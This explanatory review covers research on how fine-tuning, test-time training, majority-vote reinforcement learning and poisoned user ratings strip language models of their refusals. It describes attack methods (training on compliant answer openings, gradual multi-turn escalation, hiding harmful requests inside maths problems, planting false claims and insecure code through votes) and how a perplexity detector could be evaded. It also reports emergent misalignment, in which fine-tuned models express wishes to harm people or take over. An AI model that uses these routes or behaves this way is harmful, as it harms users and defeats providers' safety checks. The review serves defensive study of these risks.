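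| What the requester controls | What the model trains on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | The request | $-\log p(x)$ |
| The request and some examples | Other harmful requests, each with the first words of an answer that complies | $-\sum_i \log p(x_i,y_i)$ |
| The request and the start of its answer | The first words of an answer that complies | $-\log p(a\mid x)$ |

The first row corresponds to services that train on the prompt, and the second to services that train on examples supplied with the prompt. The third is a simplified version of methods that use reinforcement learning while the model works on a problem. The attacker supplies only words that could begin a harmful answer, never a complete one.

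### Why a few steps can undo refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, so its first few words largely determine whether it refuses. An apology is most likely to be followed by a refusal, and an agreement to help by the help itself. The update only has to make agreement the most likely opening, because the model already learned the harmful material in its original training.

Some invented numbers show how small the change can be. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time. The log-odds of complying are then about −4.6. If the update raises them by 3.5, the model complies 25% of the time and still refuses in most attempts. But an attacker can ask again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of ten succeeds with probability

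$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which rises from 10% to 94%. Real attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so measured gains are usually smaller, but ASR@10 (the share of harmful requests answered at least once in ten attempts) still reacts strongly to modest changes.

Antonelli and colleagues checked that the training was responsible by placing the same examples in the prompt without updating the model. Averaged over seven models, ASR@10 was 10.9% with the examples in the prompt and 94.9% after training on them. Five of the seven models refused every request when the examples were only in the prompt.

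Training on examples from one category, such as cybercrime, also removed refusals in others, such as harassment and violence. Almost every pairing of categories gave an ASR@10 above 85%. A single example did serious damage in most configurations, so a provider can't rely on capping the number of examples.

An operator cannot reliably detect such an update by checking how often the model refuses harmless requests. Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, originally refused 12.8% of a set of harmless requests. With a LoRA adapter trained on the attacker's examples, it refused 61.0% after one training step and 0.7% after five.

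### Results by model size

The main tests used 50 harmful requests and seven open models. The table gives each model's highest ASR@10 with a LoRA adapter across the step counts tested, which ranged from one to ten.

| Model | Parameters | No update | Request only | With examples | With start of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
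| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Average | | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

The averages of 95% and 93% change little if every model takes the same number of steps. The best average is then still 95% for the attack with examples, and 89% for the attack with the start of the answer. The rise from 4% to 17% is less robust, because it depends on choosing the best number of steps for each model after seeing the results. With the same number for all models, the average is between 6% and 13%.

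The two largest models resisted the mildest attack, in which the requester supplies only the request. On a second benchmark with 100 requests, their ASR@10 rose by at most 1 percentage point. But on 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, Qwen3 32B rose from 10.4% to 25.0%, while Llama 3 70B didn't change. Antonelli and colleagues reused training settings from smaller models, so an attack tuned for the large ones might do better. Size gave little protection once the attacker could supply data, although the large models generally needed more steps before they complied.

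TTT also strengthens attacks that work through the prompt alone. One published prompt attack had an ASR@10 of 68% against Llama 3 8B without an update. Combined with training on examples, it came close to 100%. It reached 72% after a single training step, when training alone had almost no effect. A provider that tests its prompt defenses and its update mechanism separately would miss this combined effect.

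### A test on a commercial service

No provider offered a dedicated TTT service when Antonelli and colleagues ran their tests, so they used Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune open models with LoRA and choose the number of steps. Researchers had already used Tinker for legitimate TTT.

On GPT-OSS 120B, ASR@10 reached 100% with examples and 98% with the start of the answer. Training on the request alone had no effect. The attack cost less than $2 and reused the settings from the local experiments without tuning them for Tinker.

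The results for Qwen3 8B were less regular. ASR@10 for the attack with examples fell from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten, while the rate for the attack with the start of the answer rose from 86% to 100%. More training does not always help the attacker, possibly because too much of it can break the model's output.

This test shows that a few remote training steps can remove a hosted model's refusals. It is weaker evidence about future TTT products, because a provider that updates the model automatically could choose the data, loss and number of steps itself.

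### Broken answers that look like successes

A model that trains repeatedly on a few words may repeat those words, write gibberish, or agree to help and then stop. These responses don't help an attacker, but a language model used as a judge can misclassify them as compliance.

To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge, Llama 3 70B, on 300 answers that people had already labeled and 50 broken ones from their own experiments. The judge was correct on 91% of the original 300 but called all 50 broken answers harmful, which lowered its accuracy on the combined set to 78%.

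The judge's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, but the paper describes this drop as an overestimate of attack success by "up to 13 percentage points". The size of the drop depends on how many broken answers were added. The judge classified 273 answers correctly in both cases, first out of 300 and then out of 350. If 100 broken answers had been added instead of 50 and the judge had misclassified them all, its accuracy would have fallen to 68%. In a real test, the error depends on how often the update breaks the model.

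The remedy is to check whether an answer has any substance before checking whether it is harmful. A set of simple rules caught 45 of the 50 broken answers. A second language model caught all 50, but it also rejected some genuine answers that the benchmark had cut short, until the researchers told it that answers might be truncated. With that change, accuracy was 92.3%. The success rates in the table above count only answers that passed this check, so broken output doesn't explain them.

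### Comparing the model before and after

The same paper proposes a detector that checks how the requester's data changes the model, without inspecting the data itself. The provider keeps a private set of harmful questions, each paired with the beginning of an answer that complies, and measures the model's perplexity on each pair before and after the update. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, so it should fall if the update has weakened refusals in general.

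Let $D_i$ be the perplexity of answer $i$ before the update minus its perplexity afterwards. The detector computes

$$d=\frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average drop and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the drops. It flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which the provider sets separately for each model.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes $d$ larger when the drop in perplexity is consistent across answers. Suppose the provider has four reference answers, and their perplexities fall by 15, 10, 20 and 5. The average drop is 12.5, the standard deviation is about 6.5, and $d$ is 1.9. If one answer falls by 50 and the others don't change, the average is again 12.5, but the standard deviation is 25 and $d$ is 0.5. The thresholds in the paper range from 0.56 to 0.91, so the detector would flag the first update and pass the second.

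Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models with LoRA adapters trained on supplied examples. Harmful updates were trained on harmful requests, and harmless ones on ordinary instructions or mathematics problems. They set each threshold using half the updates and tested it on the other half. The detector flagged every harmful update and at most 2% of the harmless ones.

These are encouraging results from a small test. Each model faced 50 harmless updates in the second half, so 2% means one false alarm. Even with no false alarms in 50 updates, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. At a rate of 2%, a service that performs a million updates a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day, so it would need a second check that uses little compute. The detector also delays each answer, because the provider has to run the updated model on the whole reference set first.

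The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector. Antonelli and colleagues expect that such an attacker could probably evade it by learning or guessing the private answers, or by training the model to comply while keeping perplexity steady on a similar public set. The 100% detection rate was therefore measured only against attackers who made no attempt to hide.

### Updates that last for a conversation

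An attacker may not need to hide deliberately. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that answers each message, then trains an adapter on it and keeps the adapter until the conversation ends. The service never trains on its own answers. The attacker can only send messages, and the model answers the final harmful request before training on it.

The attacker starts with a harmless question and moves toward the harmful request in small steps. This is a known way to get around refusals even when the model is frozen, so the researchers sent the same messages to frozen and updating versions of four open models, using 100 harmful requests. Updating raised the success rate of a single attempt by an average of 13 percentage points, and the rate of at least one success in ten attempts (ASR@10) by 22 points.

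ASR@10 rose most on the models that had been most resistant with frozen parameters, from 20% to 51% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 19% to 43% on a small Gemma 4 model. On two Qwen models, it started at 67% and 69% and rose to 85% on both.

Feng and colleagues then isolated the effect of the training by asking Qwen3 8B only the final question, without the conversation. ASR@10 was 5% with the original adapter and 35% with the one trained during the attack. The trained adapter alone therefore weakened the refusal, though much less than the adapter and conversation did together.

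Most of the extra risk disappeared when the service answered the attacker's messages but trained on other text, whether that was harmless text on the same topic, harmful text on a different topic, or unrelated harmless instructions. This result qualifies a claim by Antonelli and colleagues that training at test time is enough by itself to erode safety. Even in their mildest setting, where the attacker adds no data, the model still trains on a harmful request.

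The two papers also differ on how far the damage spreads to other subjects. Training on examples that pair requests with compliant openings removed refusals across categories. Adapters trained on messages alone mainly affected the request at the end of their own conversation. When these adapters were given requests without the conversation, a single attempt succeeded on 8% of the requests from their own conversations and 2.1% of those from other conversations, compared with 1% for the original adapter. A likely reason is that the examples teach a general habit of agreeing, whereas the messages contain no answers.

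This narrow effect defeats the perplexity detector. In an idealized case where a share $s$ of the reference answers becomes less surprising by the same amount and the rest stay the same, the score is about

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

and the size of the drop cancels out. With the published threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3 8B, the update has to affect more than 37% of the reference answers before the detector flags it. An update that unlocks one harmful subject completely would pass.

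In the actual test, the detector flagged none of the 100 attack conversations on Qwen3 8B, including the 73 in which the attack succeeded on a single attempt. Setting a new threshold from some of these conversations didn't help. Feng and colleagues also scored each message's update separately and took the highest score. With the published threshold, this version flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of 400 ordinary conversations, so it didn't distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations.

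Checking the messages before training on them worked much better. A separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, classified each message in isolation and flagged at least one in every attack before the final request. On average, this happened at about the seventh of twelve messages. The provider could then end the conversation or answer without training, but would still need to measure how many innocent conversations the filter interrupts.

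An attacker could try to get past this filter with messages that look harmless individually. Feng and colleagues tested two existing attacks of this kind, but without the filter. The attacks sometimes succeeded, but not consistently more often against the updating model than against a frozen one. In those tests, hiding the harmful content also kept it out of the training data. A harder test would use messages designed both to pass the filter and to steer the update.

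### Rewarding the most common answer

The updates described so far make a piece of text more probable. Test-time reinforcement learning instead has the model attempt a problem many times, then gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that reaches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. If six of ten attempts at a mathematics problem give 12 and the other four give different numbers, the six are rewarded, and training makes 12 more likely. The method can be used without knowing the correct answer, and it helps when the most common answer is usually right.

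*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways the majority vote can go wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a sample of its answers may happen to have a different majority. Sampling more answers fixes only the second problem. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a larger sample makes training more likely to reward the wrong answer.

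The reward doesn't take safety into account. When a harmful request enters the stream of problems, the vote rewards the most common answer, whether it is a refusal or harmful advice. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested the effects on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on a mix of 60 jailbreaks for every 100 competition mathematics problems. The jailbreaks were prompts that others had written to get around refusals.

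Training on mathematics alone barely changed how often jailbreaks worked, except that one model became much safer against one collection of jailbreaks. Adding jailbreaks to the mathematics usually strengthened refusals. Across five models and three collections, the attack success rate on prompts held back from training fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The rise was from 82% to 94%, in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

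Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whatever the model already does. This fits most, but not all, of the 15 cases. In three of them, jailbreaks initially succeeded more than half the time. One is the rise from 82% to 94%. In another, the rate barely changed, from 90% to 88%. In the third, it fell from 74% to 0%, even though the model had complied more often than not before training.

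### Why refusals win the vote

Training strengthened refusals more than compliance. Khattar and colleagues attribute this largely to how the system counts votes. It can't compare whole answers, so it uses the last token of each one as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so their labels match, while harmful answers vary and seldom have matching labels.

It may also explain how refusals can win the vote when they are a minority of the attempts. Suppose a model refuses in four of ten attempts and complies in six. If the four refusals end with the same word and the six harmful answers end with six different words, the refusals' word is the most common label, with four votes, and training rewards refusing.

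This protection is an unintended side effect of the labeling rule. A rule that grouped answers by meaning could put the six harmful answers together and reward them. An operator who extends the vote to more kinds of question should therefore retest the model's refusals.

Some of the apparent gain in safety may also come from damage to the model. After training with jailbreaks, some models gave the same stock reply to many problems, and one often answered "0" whatever the question. A model in that state would also give fewer harmful answers. The reported success rates don't distinguish deliberate refusals from useless answers.

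### The effect on mathematics and ordinary requests

The mixed stream lowered mathematics accuracy in all 15 cases, by 1.5 to 14 percentage points, compared with training on mathematics alone. In eight cases the model ended up less accurate than before any training. Llama 3 8B started at 6.5% and reached 14.0% with clean data, but fell to 0% when the stream included one collection of jailbreaks. Part of the loss may come from less training on mathematics, since the mixed runs were 40% longer to make up for the added prompts but would have needed to be 60% longer to include the same amount of mathematics.

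Harmless data usually reduced safety more than jailbreaks did. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with ordinary instructions, the ASR rose on all five models by 2 to 16 points, with the largest increase from 4% to 20%. They attribute this to the reward for following instructions, which they say makes the model more willing to follow any instruction, including a harmful one. They didn't test this explanation directly, but operators who look only for malicious data could miss the effect whatever its cause.

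An attacker can also overcome the advantage refusals have in the vote. If a request combines a harmful task with a mathematics problem, answers that comply with both can still agree on a number, and training rewards the compliance along with the number. With such requests, the ASR on Llama 3 8B rose from 1% to 45%, and the model's mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. With a different collection of jailbreaks, the ASR on the same model rose at first but returned to its original level before training ended.

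One simple defense is to give no reward unless the majority answer is a number. When Khattar and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model with plain jailbreaks, it prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy. It failed on two Qwen models when the requests combined both tasks, because those answers contain a number. Removing harmful requests before training would address the cause more directly, but it wouldn't prevent the harm from ordinary instructions.

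These models trained for hundreds of steps without a reset, so anyone who used them afterwards would get the changed version. If a customer runs the method on a private copy, the harm stays with that customer and its users, but if a provider runs it on everyone's requests, an attacker can change the answers that other users receive. The experiments used small models and a large share of injected prompts, and they don't show how few prompts an attacker would need on a busy service.

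### Ratings that change the model for everyone

Learning from ratings is slower, but the update normally reaches every user. Hillel and colleagues asked whether one ordinary user could use ratings to plant false information. The attacker chooses the prompts and votes on the answers, but the model writes them.

The attacker has to get the model to produce the false statement at least some of the time and then upvote it. Suppose the model does so with probability $p$. A share $p$ of the attempts then gives the attacker something to upvote. In a simple model with two possible answers, each upvote raises the score of the false one in proportion to $1-p$, since little is left to gain when the model already prefers it. The total push is proportional to

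$$p(1-p)$$

which is largest when the two answers are equally likely. The attacker therefore looks for prompts that leave the model undecided. GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43% of trials with such prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B in 47%. The GPT-5 trials tested only this first step. No one trained GPT-5 on the votes.

Hillel and colleagues built a simulated record of user feedback, usually with 2,000 entries. A tenth came from the attacker, who upvoted false statements and downvoted normal answers. The rest came from a public collection of ratings. They trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, on this record and then asked it about the false statements without the attacker's prompts.

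In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that endorsed a made-up animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%, and the share that endorsed false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed, so a provider who checked only general ability would have missed these increases.

The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 entries, up to 40% of them malicious, it went back to its normal answers about the animal and the news. With 10,000 entries, half of them malicious, it repeated the false claims in 16% of its answers. It is evidently much easier to teach a model to pick a false statement from two options than to write one itself.

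Insecure code was the exception. After training on the standard record of 2,000 entries, the model left out a security check on web connections in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily make a model favor something it can already do than replace what it has learned about a subject. Code assistants that learn from votes therefore deserve particular care.

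The training method also made a large difference. The main results come from KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the planted claims appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of written ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but they are far smaller than the 51% to 65% for the made-up animal. The weakness therefore isn't confined to one method, but it may not be equally serious in all of them.

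Honest votes did little to dilute the attack. With 100 malicious entries among 10,000 normal ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice tests. According to Hillel and colleagues, this is because the attacker's votes all push the same way on one subject, while other users' votes are mostly about other things. Limiting how many votes one account can cast on a subject should therefore help more than limiting the malicious share of the whole record.

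Real feedback can be so scarce that a few hundred fake reactions matter. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "Love" reactions that people gave to the Meta AI chatbot, which appeared on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a million messages would yield about 1,000 reactions, and attackers who added 200 more would account for a sixth of the total.

That system first trains a reward model to predict the reactions, then trains the chatbot on a combination of that model's score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The safety score is useful even without an attacker, because people seldom love a refusal and the reaction score sometimes penalized correct refusals. But a safety score designed to catch harmful answers might not penalize a false report about interest rates.

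All of this evidence on planted claims comes from simulated votes and models with 7 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues didn't attack a commercial system, and providers may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't see. Providers can also test the new model before anyone uses it, which per-request training doesn't allow. The tests should include open-ended questions on subjects where votes are unusually concentrated, and programming tasks in which the model could leave out a security check.

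## What customer fine-tuning does to a model's refusals

Customer fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals for as long as the model stays in service, while test-time training can weaken them for one answer or one conversation.

### Prompting a model and training it

A jailbreak prompt changes only the input $x$ in $P_\Phi(y\mid x)$, the probability of an answer $y$, and leaves the parameters $\Phi$ as the provider tested them. The jailbreak has to appear in each conversation, where the provider can look for it, and a later version of the model may resist it. Fine-tuning changes $\Phi$, so it can affect the answer to any input, including requests unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The model may then answer a harmful question that is plainly worded. A filter for jailbreak wording can't catch that question, though a filter for harmful subjects still can.

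Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, came close to directly comparing prompting with fine-tuning. They wrote instructions telling a model to take on a more obedient persona. When the instructions were only in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo (a closed OpenAI model) and Llama 2 7B (an open Meta model) gave no fully harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. After training on ten examples of the persona, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 87.3% of the requests and Llama 2 to up to 72.1%. The ten examples contained nothing openly harmful, so this was an early case of covert fine-tuning.

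Qi and colleagues also point out that developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, whereas none of the attacks in their paper needed more than a hundred harmful ones.

### The attacks of 2023

In the same paper's best-known result, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied, removed most of its refusals for less than $0.20. The 330 test requests covered eleven categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and none of the requests appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and the rates below count only answers that scored 5.

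A month later, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tried a similar attack on GPT-4, then the most capable model available (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2023). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training.) They held out 59 prohibited requests for testing, and a person judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful training examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
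|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The original GPT-4 answered 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model answered 56. Those four requests were mild, such as one for tax advice and one for an article promoting gambling, so the original model probably gave dangerous answers less than 6.8% of the time.

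Fine-tuning left GPT-4 nearly as capable as before, even though the answers in the training data came from a weaker model. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and the largest drop on any of five benchmarks was 3 points. Zhan and colleagues also tried 16 harder requests. The fine-tuned model answered ten directly and the other six after a short conversation, while the original GPT-4 still refused those six after the same conversation. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245, including a guess at the price of fine-tuning GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't yet sell it openly.

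OpenAI's checks improved during these months. Qi and colleagues saw no sign that their attacks had triggered any checks. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, it began filtering some harmful prompts, but the training examples they had used still passed. When Pelrine and colleagues later tried the same examples, the moderation filter blocked them. The filter also rejected sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples that Pelrine and colleagues had prepared for GPT-4.

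The filter didn't stop most of their other attempts, which aimed at narrower harms such as misinformation. After training on conspiracy theories, GPT-4 gave truthful answers to only 6.6% of open-ended questions, even on theories it hadn't trained on. When the researchers worded the question differently from the training data, 60% of its answers on those new theories were truthful, and it got 80% of yes-or-no questions about them right. Hillel and colleagues found the opposite pattern with user ratings, where false claims appeared mostly in multiple-choice answers, so a tester should use both formats.

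Another attempt targeted private data. After training on ten e-mail addresses of public figures, GPT-4 supplied addresses for 20 AI researchers who weren't in the training data. Ten were correct, but eight of those were easy to guess from the person's name, so only two are good evidence that training had released something private. In the third attempt, GPT-4 learned to insert a web address of the attacker's choice into example code, where a programmer might copy it without noticing. It did this for three of four test questions. These two tests show that the behaviors are possible, but they are too small to give a good estimate of how often they would occur.

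### Damage nobody intended

A customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Such a customer has no reason to evade the provider's checks and would probably welcome a warning. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a chatbot for high-school students and assumes the original model's safeguards are still in place.

The table gives the results of fine-tuning on data with no harmful purpose. The first five rows come from the 2023 paper and the rest from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The starting rates differ partly because the tests used different standing instructions.

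| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Alpaca) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Dolly) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | General instructions (Dolly) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Questions about pictures | 0% | 18.8% |
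| Llama 2 7B | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Each of the last three | 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.9% |

Whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals depends on the model as well as the data. Training on the conversation summaries made Llama 2 much less safe but barely affected Gemma. In the 2023 tests, careless training settings made the damage worse. The damage also varied by subject, and refusals were consistently among the weakest on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so an average over all subjects can hide a large loss in one.

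A test that asks harmful questions plainly can miss the damage from fine-tuning. Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on two harmless datasets, one after the other. It then gave fully harmful answers to 3.5% of plain requests, but to 80.8% of requests that included the first words of a compliant answer. The original GPT-4 consistently refused even when given those words. In the same test, training on 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs alone raised the rate from 0.8% to 71.2%, while training on 1,000 Alpaca examples raised it only to 1.3%.

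These figures can't be compared with those from the other 2023 papers. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 63.7% on this test and 1.8% on Qi and colleagues' test of harmful examples.

### Data that someone else has poisoned

An outsider may need to plant only a few bad examples in an innocent customer's data. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 2,269 ordinary examples mixed with a few hostile answers about Hillary Clinton, then asked it twenty questions about her. The original model gave one negative answer. The fine-tuned model gave six when the data included 15 hostile examples, less than 0.7% of the total, and twenty when it included 30. With so few questions, the rise from one to six is weak evidence on its own, but the result with 30 examples leaves little doubt. General performance didn't suffer, so a customer who checked only that would not have noticed the change.

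This experiment changed how the model treated one person and did not test whether it would answer harmful requests in general, so the paper's abstract overstates the effect of the 15 examples when it describes them as removing "core safeguards".

A model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up that other model's misbehavior, even if the customer reads every line of the data and finds nothing objectionable. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a "teacher" model that misbehaved and wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a second model trained on the rest could still pick up the misbehavior.

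### Why so little training is enough

The leading explanation for these results is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment in their 2024 paper. Split the chance of a harmful answer into the chance that the model starts to comply and the chance that it then carries on:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=P(\text{starts to comply}\mid x)\times P(\text{carries on}\mid x,\ \text{start})$$

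In a made-up example, a model without safety training starts to comply with a harmful request 80% of the time and, once it has started, continues 90% of the time, so it fully complies 72% of the time. Safety training could cut the first rate to 0.1% and leave the second unchanged. Full compliance would then fall to 0.09%, and the model would look very safe. But an attacker who restores the first rate to 80% brings full compliance back to 72%.

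Fine-tuning changes the first factor fastest. Training on a token with probability $p$ raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the safe model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001 and each later word a probability of 0.9, the increase is proportional to 0.999 for the first word and 0.1 for each later word. A few training steps on harmful examples therefore mainly affect the part of the answer that safety training had changed.

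Several experiments in the 2024 paper support this account. The researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to harmful answers before and after safety training. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens but were similar for later ones. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Starting with a refusal therefore gives a model without safety training most of the apparent safety of a model with it.

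The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect. During a harmful fine-tuning run, the attack's success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer. Limiting how much training could change the predictions for the first five tokens prevented most of the attack's effect, which is the best evidence that these tokens matter causally.

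Safety training mainly shapes the start of an answer because people who write example refusals put the refusal first, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then declines. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning (2025)* adds that the training signal is strongest on early tokens and fades later in the answer.

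### What the first words don't explain

Shallow safety training may be only part of the problem, because deeper training didn't fully protect a model's refusals from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After that, supplying forty tokens of a harmful answer worked only 4.5% of the time, and the model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its refusals, although less completely in several cases. This may be because the deeper training was itself a short round of fine-tuning, which a second round could undo. Training a model this way from the beginning might make its refusals harder to remove, but the experiment couldn't test that.

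Other studies examine the weakness inside the network. *Any-Depth Alignment (2025)* reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The information needed to stop is therefore present well after the first words, but it doesn't reliably affect what the model writes next. *When Safety Routing Breaks (2026)* similarly finds that the internal representation of safety survives harmless fine-tuning, but changes in the network's late layers disrupt its connection to refusal.

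These findings are compatible with the shallow account, in which safety training may have built a connection that works mainly at the start of an answer, and fine-tuning may break it. They fit less well with the idea that a few bad examples in an otherwise harmless dataset cause the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared randomly chosen examples with those predicted to conflict most and least with safety, and all three groups did comparable harm. Deleting the most suspicious examples from ordinary data may therefore not protect a customer.

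*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* offers a more mathematical explanation. It argues that harmless training may at first avoid the parameter changes that matter for safety, but that the curvature of the training problem then bends its path toward them. On this theory, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16. A model could then pass safety tests after a short training run only because the damage was still too small to detect. The actual behavior of models is less regular. In the 2023 experiments with Alpaca, more passes through the data didn't necessarily produce more harmful answers, perhaps because too much training also lowered the quality of the answers.

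The shallow account is still the best single explanation of why explicit attacks work so quickly. It explains less fully why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, and it doesn't imply that protecting the first words of a response is enough. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment (2026)* attributes the shallowness to a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written, and argues that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond attacks on the first words.

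### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also cause a problem that has little to do with refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without mentioning that it was insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the usual figure of about 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions the original researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

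Unlike a model that is simply jailbroken, such a model can keep refusing direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions become malicious (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). A provider that tests only refusals could therefore approve it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each set produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice didn't. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to spot by reading the data. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

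A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse also became misaligned, so shallow safety training can't be the cause here. Wang and colleagues attribute the misalignment to features inside the model that correspond to malicious characters. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this explanation, training on bad advice in one field strengthens these features, which then affect answers on every subject. For a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

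### How often it happens

Replications have found less dramatic results than the first reports. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained twelve open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three became misaligned once, and the other seven never did. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate this effect from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

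Size doesn't reliably protect a model from becoming misaligned through fine-tuning. In earlier work, Qwen3 32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit? (2026)* reports rates of 27% to 35% for models trained on medical, financial or sports advice. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

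The models that did become misaligned had usually learned the task first. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of seven runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't access intermediate copies, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. An honest customer could use either method. The runs used only two random seeds, though, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that a saved copy is safe.

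Whether ordinary customer data causes emergent misalignment is less certain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the malicious features to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. Wang and colleagues also found that natural human data had little effect unless the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Customers who generate their training data with another model may therefore run more risk than those who use documents written by people.

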